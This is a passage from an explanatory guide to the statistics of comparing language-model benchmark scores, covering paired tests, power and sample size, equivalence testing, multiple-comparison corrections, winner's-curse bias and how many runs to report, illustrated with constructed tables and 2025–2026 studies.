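Comparing the models question by question cancels only the shared difficulty of the questions. The variation between runs remains in full, because luck in A's answers is independent of luck in B's. In the example, this variation makes up about a quarter of the variance of the paired gap, even after averaging three runs.

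Some teams skip the pairing and call the result cautious. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) does so in some of its comparisons and acknowledges that its intervals are wider than necessary. A wide interval is cautious when a team claims that two models differ, but not when it claims that they don't, because the extra width then favors its claim.

The paired interval can also leave out variation that affects a whole model. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training data with three training seeds. They averaged each problem's results over the seeds, then resampled the problems to get an interval. They state that this interval doesn't cover variation between training seeds and report each seed's result separately. A new seed, or a server fault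 that affects a whole run, can raise or lower scores on many problems at once, and the spread of differences across problems doesn't show this.

### How many questions a 2-point gap needs

The power of a comparison is the chance that it finds a significant difference when there is a true difference of a given size. If B's true advantage were 2 points, the paired comparison on 198 questions would have a power of only about 13%. The observed gap would have to be at least 4.9 points to be significant, so whenever the comparison found B significantly better, it would exaggerate B's lead by a factor of more than two.

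Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The number of questions required is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD²/gap²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and SD is the standard deviation of the differences. With an SD of 0.35 and a gap of 0.02, N is about 2,400. A 1-point gap needs four times as many. With 198 questions, the smallest true gap that this comparison would detect 80% of the time is 7.0 points.

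More runs would help only a little in this example. Even with unlimited runs of both models, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 1,800 questions. Repeated runs help more on Miller's hypothetical benchmark, where a model's chances of success on the questions are evenly spread. If that benchmark has 198 questions and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, going from one to ten answers per question cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

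A paired comparison needs a sample-size formula for paired data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that common power calculators focus on unpaired comparisons. For the constructed example, the unpaired formula gives about 6,700 questions, almost three times as many as the comparison needs.

### Showing that two models are equally good

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that two models are equivalent; an interval that includes zero isn't enough. They first choose a margin small enough to ignore, then usually count the models as equivalent if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. For A and B, the 90% paired interval is −2.1 to +6.1 points. With a margin of 5 points, the data show that B is not meaningfully worse than A, but they can't rule out that it is meaningfully better.

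In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested how often models agreed with human graders on whether 200 proofs should pass. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.5% and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%, with overlapping intervals. The paired difference was +2.0 points, with a 90% interval of −2.0 to +6.0. The cheaper model was therefore no worse than the expensive one within a 5-point margin, but Grayzel could not call them equivalent because the interval extended past +5.

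The 87.5% was also the best of GPT-OSS-120B's four runs, which averaged 85.1%. On the sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B led another cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 1.5 points. When Grayzel graded all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash led by 3.1 points.

Showing that two models are equivalent within a small margin also takes a large benchmark. To have 80% power to show that A and B are within 2 points of each other, a team would need about 2,600 questions, even if the true gap were zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives lower figures, 749 questions for GPQA and 2,164 for MMLU, for comparing a compressed model with its original. These figures are lower because compressed models answer many questions exactly as their originals do, which makes the differences less variable.

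### Choosing a paired test

McNemar's test is the usual choice when each model has answered every question once and each answer is right or wrong. It ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models were equally good, each remaining question would be equally likely to favour either one. With one run each, A and B would disagree on about 36 of the 198 questions. Suppose B alone is right on 20 and A alone on 16. Tossing a fair coin 36 times gives a split at least that uneven 62% of the time, so the 2-point gap is no evidence of a difference.

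The test also sets the minimum gap that one run per model can establish. If the models disagree on m questions and the same model is right on all of them, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which first falls below 0.05 at m = 6. On a benchmark of N questions, a gap smaller than 6/N therefore cannot be significant at the 0.05 level. The minimum is 3.0 percentage points for 198 questions and 13.3 percentage points for the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench.

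*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) applies this to agent benchmarks. On a set of 48 SWE-bench tasks, the smallest gap that can be significant is 12.5 points. Reaching 80% power takes a true gap of 20.7 points, because in practice each agent solves some tasks that the other fails. On AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, the smallest gap that can be significant is 18.2 points, but the best and worst agents are only 15.2 points apart, so no two agents can differ significantly under the test.

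With several runs, a model's average on a question can be a fraction, so McNemar's test no longer fits, but a permutation test does. The analyst swaps the two models' averages on a random selection of questions, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one. In a paired bootstrap, the analyst instead redraws the questions at random, keeping each question's two results together, to get an interval for the gap.

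The permutation test has to swap A's and B's scores question by question. Shuffling their six whole-run scores gives only 20 arrangements, so the two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.10, the same limit as in the Mann–Whitney test.

For a plain average over hundreds of questions, these methods and the standard-error formula give nearly the same answer. Wang shows that the bootstrap and the sign test (the coin-toss calculation above) use the same main approximation. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. The bootstrap is useful for scores that aren't simple averages, such as a median or a ratio. Permutation tests are a good choice for small benchmarks. The software library *evalci* (2026) tries every pattern of swaps for 12 questions or fewer, and samples patterns at random for more.

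Related questions have to stay together in any of these tests. Grayzel's 200 proofs covered only 30 problems, so he repeated his comparisons by resampling whole problems, each with all its proofs, and his main conclusions held.

### Wang's measurements across many model pairs

Pairing requires results for every question, which few tables provide. Wang's study is useful here because it suggests what the paired standard error usually is. He collected question-level results from many benchmarks and measured the variation in the gap for more than 100,000 pairs of models, keeping pairs with similar scores. For most benchmarks, he found that

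SE(gap) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is one model's accuracy and each model answers every question once. This is simply the standard error of a single model's score.

Wang explains this by assuming that two models have the same chance u of solving each question, so that the whole gap between their scores comes from luck in the answers. The variance of the gap per question is then the average of 2u(1 − u). If most questions have a u near 0 or 1, following a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, that average is exactly p(1 − p). With one run per model, the constructed example would have a paired standard error of 3.0 points, reasonably close to the rule's 3.2.

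His second finding is that variation between runs typically contributes more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Much of the error from the choice of questions cancels in a paired comparison, but run-to-run variation doesn't. Repeated runs can therefore help compare two models even if, as Zhou and colleagues found for their coding benchmark, they would hardly narrow a single model's interval. With the median figures from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, run-to-run variation would be the larger part of the error in a paired comparison if the correlation between the two models' chances of success were above about 0.66.

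Wang illustrates the combined effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

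Averaging can help more when the two models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per question, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. When he averaged each question's score over five successive versions of each model, the gap rose to 3.5 standard errors.

Question-level results also give a better estimate of the run SD. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 coin-flip questions, the variance estimated from the five run scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from the individual answers. If the run SD estimated from question-level results were also 1.5 points for A and B, the run-only interval of −1.4 to +5.5 would shrink to about −0.4 to +4.4, because the multiplier would fall from 2.78 to about 1.96. The question-level estimate works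 only if nothing affects a whole run at once.

On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models near the level of random guessing vary more independently than the rule predicts. Lowering the temperature reduces variation between runs but increases variation between questions. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, variation between runs was larger at temperature 0.8 and variation between questions was larger at 0.2, though the total stayed about the same. Wang's data cover only tests of correctness, and he did not adjust for questions that come in groups.

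Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In one of his hypothetical cases, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B has a 61% chance. With enough answers, the difference becomes statistically significant. But if each model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer, both score 100%. Whether the one-point difference matters depends on how people will use the models.

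### Paired tests in a 2026 benchmark

*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 330 problems from current materials research. It compared them with paired permutation tests and labelled every gap that was not significant as unresolved. GPT-6-Astra scored 53.7% and GPT-6-Sol 51.4%, and this 2.3-point gap was unresolved. GPT-6-Astra's 6.1-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro was significant (p < 0.01).

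The second comparison shows how much pairing can help detect a difference. GPT-6-Astra's 95% interval was 48.9% to 58.4%. An interval of the same width around DeepSeek V4 Pro's 47.6% would reach 52.4%, so a reader using the overlap rule would see no difference. An unpaired test would also find no significant difference, because the gap would be only about 1.8 standard errors.

The paper also reports that GPT-6-Astra ranked first in 97% of random redraws of the problems. This is compatible with "unresolved", though it sounds more decisive. If the order flips in 3% of redraws, the p-value is roughly 0.06, because the usual test is two-sided and doubles that 3%.

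### When a table gives only means and ranges

With three runs per model, a reader can recover the individual scores and calculate the run-only interval for the gap. If that interval includes zero, the table doesn't establish which model is better, even on the benchmark's own questions. Question-level data might narrow the interval a little, as they would for A and B, but they wouldn't justify a claim about new questions, because the standard error for new questions includes the run-to-run part and so can't be smaller than the run-only standard error. The gap between A and B is 1.6 run-only standard errors, so if the run SDs are right, it can't be significant for new questions, however strongly the two models' results are correlated.

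If the gap passes the run-only test, the reader still has to allow for the choice of questions. Wang's rule gives a rough threshold of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 6.2 points for a benchmark like A's and B's. This is somewhat too strict when the scores average several runs, since the paired comparison above required a gap of only 4.9 points. A gap that is significant even in an unpaired test is safer still, because two models' scores are rarely negatively correlated. Schenker and Gentleman accept checking whether confidence intervals overlap as a last resort, when the information for a proper test is unavailable and the analyst knows the method's weaknesses. To use this method, the reader would first have to convert each min–max range to a confidence interval.

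On HAL's *CORE-Bench Medium* page, GPT-4o leads GPT-4o mini by 25.2 points. Their three-run ranges are far apart, but the stronger evidence is that the gap is 7.3 standard errors when only variation between runs is counted, and 2.5 in an unpaired test that allows for the choice of tasks. The table therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o does better on tasks of this kind with that agent. Under Wang's rule, the threshold for 45 tasks is about 14.5 points, so a 2-point lead in the same table would be almost no evidence of which model is better.

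## Reviewing a whole table

When a reader compares many rows, some gaps will look convincing by chance. In a constructed example, ten equally good models have three runs each, which gives 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. Each pair has a 10% chance of having ranges that don't overlap, so a reader should expect 4.5 such pairs on average.

The run means will also differ by chance, even if all ten true scores are equal. The mean of three runs has a standard error of 0.58 run SDs, and the expected range of ten normally distributed values is 3.08 times their standard deviation. On average, the highest mean will therefore be about 1.8 run SDs above the lowest. If the run SD is 1.5 points, the expected gap between first and last place is about 2.7 points.

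### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Significance tests have the same problem. If a reader tests all 45 pairs at the 5% level, about two will differ significantly by chance. A reader who tests only the top row against the bottom one will still find a significant gap by chance more than half the time, because picking that pair required looking at all ten rows.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.0011, which requires a gap of 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's method, which is less strict, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05.

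The paper on the software library *evalci* applies Holm's method to the published MMLU scores of nine models. It highlights only the eight neighbouring pairs in the ranking but corrects for all 36 pairs, because unreported comparisons also count. Three of the eight remain unresolved. In one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo leads Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points. An unpaired test of that gap alone, on MMLU's 14,042 questions, would give a p-value of about 0.03 or less, but the corrected value is 0.065.

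The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. A ranking of ten models involves all 45 pairwise comparisons. If a team decides beforehand to compare its new model with nine rivals, it needs to correct for only those nine.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of questions a benchmark needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examines 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. A Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs raises the threshold to 3.23 standard errors, and keeping 80% power then takes about 2.1 times as many questions. Even without a correction, 11 of the 40 pairs are unresolved, as are four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. When questions are clustered by subject, six of those nine pairs are unresolved.

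That paper calls a gap "unresolved" if it is smaller than 2.8 standard errors, the true gap that a benchmark of the same size would detect 80% of the time. This standard is strict enough that one pair with a p-value of 0.049 would need about twice as many questions to meet it.

### Why the top score tends to be too high

A model's score is its long-run mean plus some luck, and sorting the rows tends to move lucky models up. In the constructed table of ten equal models, the top run mean is on average 0.89 run SDs above their shared long-run mean, and the bottom one is equally far below it. If the top model's developers test it again, its score will usually drop, although nothing has gone wrong. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

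The bias is largest when many models are close together. A model far ahead of the others would come first with or without luck, so its score is hardly biased.

Luck in the choice of questions has the same effect, because the questions may happen to suit one model and can put it first. Questions that are hard for every model don't change the order. If ten models are equally good, the top score is too high on average by about 1.1 times the standard error of a gap between two models, or 2.7 points when that standard error is 2.5 points.

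Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, ranked the entries on those tasks, and measured how far the top entry's score exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to estimate the bias for the full 500 tasks. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias.

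To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. But the correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard. If a team tries ten versions of its agent on the benchmark and submits only the best, its score has a similar bias that readers cannot estimate.

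The redraws also show how uncertain the ranks are. The two SWE-bench leaders each came first in about 30% of the redraws, and the third entry came first in 26%. Both leaders have 80% rank intervals of 1 to 6, and 13 entries share the top tier. In the LeetCode experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the 95% rank intervals span two to four places for every model but one.

### Rows that aren't comparable

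The calculations so far assume that all the rows were produced in the same way. Reviewers should check this before they test any gaps.

Some authors print the best run as the score. With three runs, the best is on average 0.85 run SDs above the long-run mean, or 1.3 points if the run SD is 1.5. If the table printed the best run for each of the ten equal models in the example, the top score would be the best of 30 runs, about 2 run SDs too high. A best-run score is easy to spot if the table also gives the range, because it equals the maximum. Without a range, the number of questions can help. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a single run always scores a multiple of 0.5%, but only about a third of three-run means do. If every reported mean in a long table is a multiple of 0.5%, the scores may be from single runs.

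Discarded runs are harder to detect. If a team makes four runs and drops the worst, the mean of the other three is 0.34 run SDs too high on average. Their range is also about a fifth narrower than that of three ordinary runs, so the result looks better and more precise. A team may have good reasons to drop a run, such as a server failure, but it should set the rule for dropping runs before seeing the scores and apply it to every model.

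Unequal numbers of runs distort the order of the rows as well as the ranges, because a score from one run varies more than an average of several. Suppose a table has ten equally good models, five with one run and five with three. A single-run model will come first about 73% of the time, and one will come last just as often.

On HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, 47 of the 49 rows have a single run and so show no range. Four entries score 42.22%, and the page ranks them 6, 7, 8 and 9, apparently in order of cost. A difference must be at least six tasks to be significant under McNemar's test. Of the 48 neighbouring pairs, only the first and second entries are that far apart, with a difference of seven tasks.

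The top row differs from the others in more than its score. It lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.78% with the scaffold Claude Code, but the same model scores 42.22% with the scaffold HAL's team used. Only this row has a second score, 95.5%, from manual checking that corrected grading errors. The other rows may contain similar errors, so 77.78% is the better score to compare them with.

### Scores copied from other papers

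Authors often copy rivals' scores from earlier papers to avoid running the models again. The copied scores may come from a different harness, the software that presents the questions and extracts the answers. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models under 26 harness configurations. Gemma4-31b scored 88% under the reference configuration. It answered 98% of the questions correctly under at least one configuration, but only 4% under all 26. Individual configurations need not score as low as 4% or as high as 98%, and testing more of them can widen the gap between the two figures but never narrow it. Still, the gap shows how many questions the model got right under some configurations and wrong under others.

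Copying published scores can distort a comparison. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran four models released by DeepSeek on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, 64 times each. Their averages were 2.2 to 6.5 points higher than DeepSeek's published scores. The difference was largest for the smallest model, which averaged 40.3%, compared with a published score of 33.8%.

Luck can't explain a 6.5-point difference between averages over so many runs. A likely cause is the researchers' default setup, which always put the correct answer first. Putting it in a random position lowered most models' scores. If another team tested its own model in the default setup and compared the result with DeepSeek's own score for the smallest model, it would report a gain of 6.5 points even if the two models were identical.

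### Studies that repeated the runs

*Evaluation is All You Need* also lists the individual runs of DeepSeek's smallest model on AIME 2024. The first three scored 26.7%, 23.3% and 23.3%. A table would show them as 24.4% (−1.1/+2.2), but the mean over all 64 runs was 31.2%. The 95% t interval from the first three runs, 19.7% to 29.2%, does not include the 64-run mean either. The run SD is about 6 points, so a three-run mean will be at least this far off about one time in twenty.

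Individual runs scored from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a mean of 31.2%. Reporting a 43.3% run as the score would overstate the mean by 12 points. When Zhu and colleagues made another 64 runs, the mean was again 31.2%. Across the four models and three benchmarks, the two 64-run means differed by at most 1.4 points.

The researchers also fixed the seed that controls the random choice of words. In 37 of 48 tests of the smallest model, sixteen repeats with one seed all gave the same result. Runs like these would have a min–max range of zero, but a different seed could change the score considerably. With some seeds, small models matched or beat larger ones on certain benchmarks.

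Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether published gains survived repetition. Several teams had trained that same small DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning and reported better results in mathematics. The researchers ran the original and nine of the new versions in one standard setup, with ten seeds on the smaller benchmarks. These are some of their results on AIME 2024, with the gains calculated from them:

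| Model | Mean ± run SD | Gain (points) | Gain in run-only standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 3.2 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10–15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reported gains, since the paper lists 32 answers per problem for the developers' own evaluation. A difference in setup is a more likely explanation.

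STILL-3's gain would be significant if it were the only comparison (p ≈ 0.02), but it isn't after correcting for nine comparisons. The gains for FastCuRL and DeepScaleR remain significant after the correction. On the next year's competition, AIME 2025, DeepScaleR gained 8.0 points, while FastCuRL's gain shrank to 4.7, which the researchers did not consider significant. This second set of problems matters because the standard errors in the table cover only variation between runs. A gap of 8 points on 30 problems is weak evidence by itself that a model would also do better on new problems.

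The paper reports a standard deviation (SD) of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but the SD on AIME can't exceed 9.1 points if the problems are independent. The largest SD in its AIME 2024 results is 8.9, so the 15 is probably a range. The paper also uses its opening figure to argue that the new methods don't significantly beat the original model, because their averages lie within the spread of that model's runs. Averages of ten runs vary much less than single runs, so this comparison would miss real gains.

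In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in English and Spanish and with two kinds of prompt. In 10 of 12 single-run rankings, at least one pair of models was in a different order than in the ranking based on all three runs.

This is less serious than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and a swap in any one of them counted. If two models are equal, a single run ranks them differently from the three-run average about 30% of the time, so a few close pairs could produce most of the swaps. The paper also treats the three-run ranking as the truth, so its finding that three runs remove all the swaps is true by definition. It reports that two runs remove about 83% of them, but for a pair of equal models the expected reduction is only about a third, from 30% to 20%.

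Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues checked whether significance decisions changed between one run and three, and none did. The standard error fell by only 5%, from 2.88 to 2.73 points. They say this roughly follows the 1/√R rule for R runs, but that rule predicts a 42% fall. Their standard error probably includes differences between questions, which extra runs don't reduce. Their results suggest that extra runs can reorder close models without giving much more evidence about which is better.

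Changing the questions can also reorder models. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual mathematics benchmark, uses several versions of each question. Four of the top ten models changed rank when the evaluation used five versions instead of three. Confidence intervals were about twice as wide with three versions as with five, as expected from the t multipliers alone.

### A constructed table with five models

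The following table is constructed. Its benchmark has 200 questions, so each is worth 0.5 points.

| Model | Score (%) | Min–max range | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 80.0 | 79.0–81.0 | 3 | This paper |
| W | 78.5 | 75.5–81.5 | 10 | This paper |
| X | 77.5 | – | 1 | Copied from another paper |
| Y | 76.0 | 75.5–76.5 | 3 | This paper |
| Z | 69.0 | 67.5–70.5 | 3 | This paper |

W's range is three times as wide as V's, but W also has more runs, which makes a wider range expected. Dividing each range by its expected size in run SDs gives estimated SDs of 6.0/3.08 = 1.95 points for W and 2.0/1.69 = 1.18 for V, a ratio of about 1.65. With only three runs of V, a ratio of that size is no evidence that W varies more.

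We know W's long-run mean more precisely than V's. The 95% t interval is about 78.5 ± 1.4 for W, compared with 80.0 ± 2.5 for V. W also had the best single run in the table, 81.5%, so it would have ranked first if the table had reported best runs.

X can't be ranked because its score has no range and may come from a different setup than the other rows. If the setups differed as much as in the GPQA example, X's true place could be first or fourth.

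The ranges for V and Y do not overlap. V's three runs solved 158, 160 and 162 questions, and Y's solved 151, 152 and 153. The run-only standard error of the 4-point gap is 0.65 points, and the 95% interval is 2.2 to 5.8 points. V therefore does better than Y on these 200 questions.

For new questions, Wang's rule gives a paired standard error of 2.8 points for single runs of models near 80%, so 2.5 is a reasonable guess for averages over three runs. With that guess, the six pairs that don't involve X compare as follows:

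| Pair | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors | p-value | p-value after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V and Z | 11.0 | 4.4 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 |
| W and Z | 9.5 | 3.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| Y and Z | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| V and Y | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| W and Y | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| V and W | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

V, W and Y all clearly beat Z, but the order of those three is unresolved. The difference between V and Y could be significant after correction if the true paired standard error were 1.7 points or less, which is possible if the two models solve nearly the same questions. V's 80.0% is probably too high. If V, W and Y were equally good, luck in the questions and runs would make the highest of their three scores about 1.5 points too high on average.

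### What to ask the authors

A reviewer of this table could send these requests, with the most valuable first:

1. Each model's result on every question in every run. A reader can then calculate the paired standard errors, keep related questions together and check the printed means. The authors already have these results, because they needed them to calculate the scores. If the questions are secret, the results can still be shared under anonymous question numbers.
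2. New runs of X in the same setup as the other models. Zhu and colleagues recommend this for every baseline. If it costs too much, the authors should move X out of the ranking and describe the setup behind its score.
3. The number of runs made and discarded for each model, with the reasons, and the number of versions of their own model that the authors tried on this benchmark before choosing one.
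4. What changed between runs, including whether each run had a new seed.
5. Tests of all the pairs that the text compares, with a correction, or the share of redraws of the questions in which each model keeps its place. Chen and colleagues report, for example, that the two GPT-6 models stayed ahead of the three other general-purpose models in 94% of redraws.
6. More runs of V, Y and Z. These come last because most of the uncertainty about new questions would remain.

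### Wording that the evidence supports

Authors can also fix many problems without new experiments by changing what they claim. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that a higher mean shows only that a model ranks first on average, while "state of the art" suggests that it is better by a meaningful margin, on most tasks and in a stable way. He compared up to 20 top models on each of ten benchmarks that combine several tasks or datasets. For each pair, he checked three things:

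- whether the average lead was more than 0.2 standard deviations of the leads on individual tasks,
- whether the leader won on more than 60% of tasks, and
- whether reversing the order would take the removal of more than a fifth of the tasks.

More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. The exact share depends on the thresholds Oh chose, and a model can truly have the higher average without winning most tasks. His results are a reason to say in what sense a table shows one model to be better than another.

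Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, do this for a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. Its answers scored 0.226 higher for completeness than a simpler system's on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 95% interval of 0.115 to 0.344. Its advantage in correctness was 0.060 under one grading method, with an interval of −0.080 to 0.200, and −0.010 under another. They claim better completeness and describe the correctness advantage as "not robust".

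For the constructed table, the authors could write: "V had the highest average of the four models we ran. On these 200 questions it scored 4.0 points above Y (95% interval for run-to-run variation: 2.2 to 5.8). V, W and Y all did better than Z, but our results do not show which of the three would do best on new questions." The last quoted sentence assumes that the paired standard errors are close to 2.5 points. "V outperforms all existing models" would claim too much. So would "V and Y perform equally well", because V's advantage on new questions could be anywhere from −0.9 to 8.9 points.

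## Choosing the number of runs and what to print

Authors can avoid many of these problems by deciding what a score is for before they choose how to print it. The same runs can serve several purposes, and each suits a different summary:

| Purpose | What to print | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the runs | Every run's score, or the mean and range if there are only three runs | A long list takes up space, and a range over many runs hides most of them |
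| Estimate the long-run mean | A 95% confidence interval and the number of runs | Very wide with two or three runs, and the usual method assumes roughly normal scores |
| Show reliability | The run SD, the worst run and the share of tasks solved in every run | A few runs estimate the SD poorly and usually miss rare failures |
| Rank models | A 95% interval for each gap, from a paired comparison | Requires both models' results on every question |

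A standard error suits readers who want to calculate a confidence interval or combine two standard errors to test a gap. Drawn as an error bar, though, it looks like a confidence interval that is too short. When a table mixes different numbers of runs, the run SD describes the spread better than the range does, because it doesn't grow with the number of runs.

### What a range does well

With three runs, a mean and a min–max range are a compact way to report every score, because a reader can work out the middle one. They omit only the order of the runs, which can matter when a table has several benchmarks. If one run of a model is the lowest on all five benchmarks, something probably went wrong during that run, since this would happen by chance only about once in 81 tables. A reader could not see this pattern from five separate ranges. With ten runs, a range gives only the lowest and highest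 scores and omits the other eight.

A range is also suitable for reporting the worst observed case, such as "the lowest of our three runs solved 24 tasks", but it doesn't show how bad a future run might be. If one run in ten fails badly, three runs will include a failure only 27% of the time, and authors would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Even with a failure rate of 63%, three runs would all avoid failure about 5% of the time, so three good runs rule out only higher rates at the 95% confidence level.

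The worst run's score also doesn't show which tasks a model can do dependably. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the Claude Code scaffold three times. It solved an average of 29 tasks (27.1%) per run, but it solved only 14 (13.1%) in all three runs, a measure called pass^3. It solved 47 (43.9%) in at least one run, which is called pass@3. For someone who needs an agent to do the same job every day, pass^3 is the relevant score, and it can't be calculated from the range of run scores.

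### Dots, standard errors and confidence intervals

In their 2007 guide for biologists, Cumming, Fidler and Vaux recommend confidence intervals or standard errors for most comparisons. When n is very small, for example 3, they advise plotting the individual data points instead.

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) argues for 95% confidence intervals as the default. AI companies often draw error bars of one standard error in each direction. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to treat two bars that don't overlap as near-certain proof of a difference. Switching to 95% intervals roughly doubles the width of the bars. Arawjo still wants authors to report standard errors, but not as error bars.

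The two pieces of advice are compatible, because a benchmark score has two sample sizes. Three runs on 500 questions are a tiny sample of runs but a fairly large sample of questions. Authors can therefore plot the three run scores as dots and add a 95% interval for the uncertainty due to the choice of questions.

Doubling a standard-error bar gives roughly a 95% interval if the standard error is calculated over hundreds of questions. If it is calculated from three run scores, the bar has to be multiplied by 4.3 instead. Arawjo acknowledges that doubling is unreliable for small samples.

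He also proposes a chart in which each bar is solid across the 95% interval and then fades towards the 99.9% interval, so that readers don't treat the end of the bar as a hard boundary. This suits intervals based on questions, but with only three runs the 99.9% interval would be absurdly wide. For HAL's GPT-4o cell, the 99.9% interval from the run scores extends 40 points on either side of the mean.

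### Choosing a run count from a pilot

Authors can make a few runs as a pilot and use them to plan the rest. They first choose how precisely they want to know the long-run mean on the same questions. For a 95% interval of ±h, the number of runs is

n = (t × run SD / h)².

The t multiplier itself depends on n, so authors can start with 1.96 and adjust.

The three runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro can serve as a pilot. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once and 14 of those every time, so its result changed between runs on 33 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the variance of the number solved is a third of 33, or 11, and the run SD is 3.3 tasks, or 3.1 points. For an interval of ±2 points, the formula gives (1.96 × 3.1/2)² = 9.2, so ten runs are enough. Calculating the interval from the run scores alone would require 12 runs, because the t multiplier is larger than 1.96.

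The pilot's SD of 3.1 points, estimated from 107 tasks, has a rough 95% interval of 2.6 to 3.5 points, which corresponds to 7 to 12 runs. If it had come from three whole-run scores instead, the interval would be 1.6 to 19.5 points, corresponding to anywhere from 3 to about 360 runs. The upper limit on the run SD, which is 4.3 points for 107 tasks and a score of 27.1%, reduces the maximum to 18 runs, as long as nothing affects a whole run at once. Saving each task's result therefore makes a pilot much more useful.

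Results for each question can also show that a pilot understates the variation between runs. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model that sorts messages by choosing from a list of answers. With their full training data, four training seeds gave scores between 86.8% and 86.9% on 1,065 test items, an SD of 0.1 points. But a new seed changed the model's answer on about 9.5% of the items, or roughly 100. If half of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the gap between two seeds would have an SD of about 0.7 points. The four scores probably agree so closely partly by luck, so a fifth could be further away, and the small SD is weak evidence that more seeds are unnecessary.

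Khan and Misri also compare the seed SD with the standard error from the choice of test items, which is 1.0 points for a single run. Even if the true seed SD were 0.1, training more seeds would hardly improve an estimate of the model's accuracy on new items.

### Runs or questions

Ten runs of the planning agent would still leave an interval of about ±6 points for its score on new tasks of the same kind. One run on 1,070 tasks would take the same number of attempts and give an interval of ±2.7 points.

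New tasks also cost money, so the best choice depends on the ratio between the cost of a new task, c_p, and the cost of one attempt, c_g. The variance formula from Zhou and colleagues, with σ_b² for differences between tasks and μ_w for variation within a task, gives a simple rule. Going from R to R + 1 runs is a better use of money than adding tasks when

c_p/c_g > R(R + 1) × σ_b²/μ_w.

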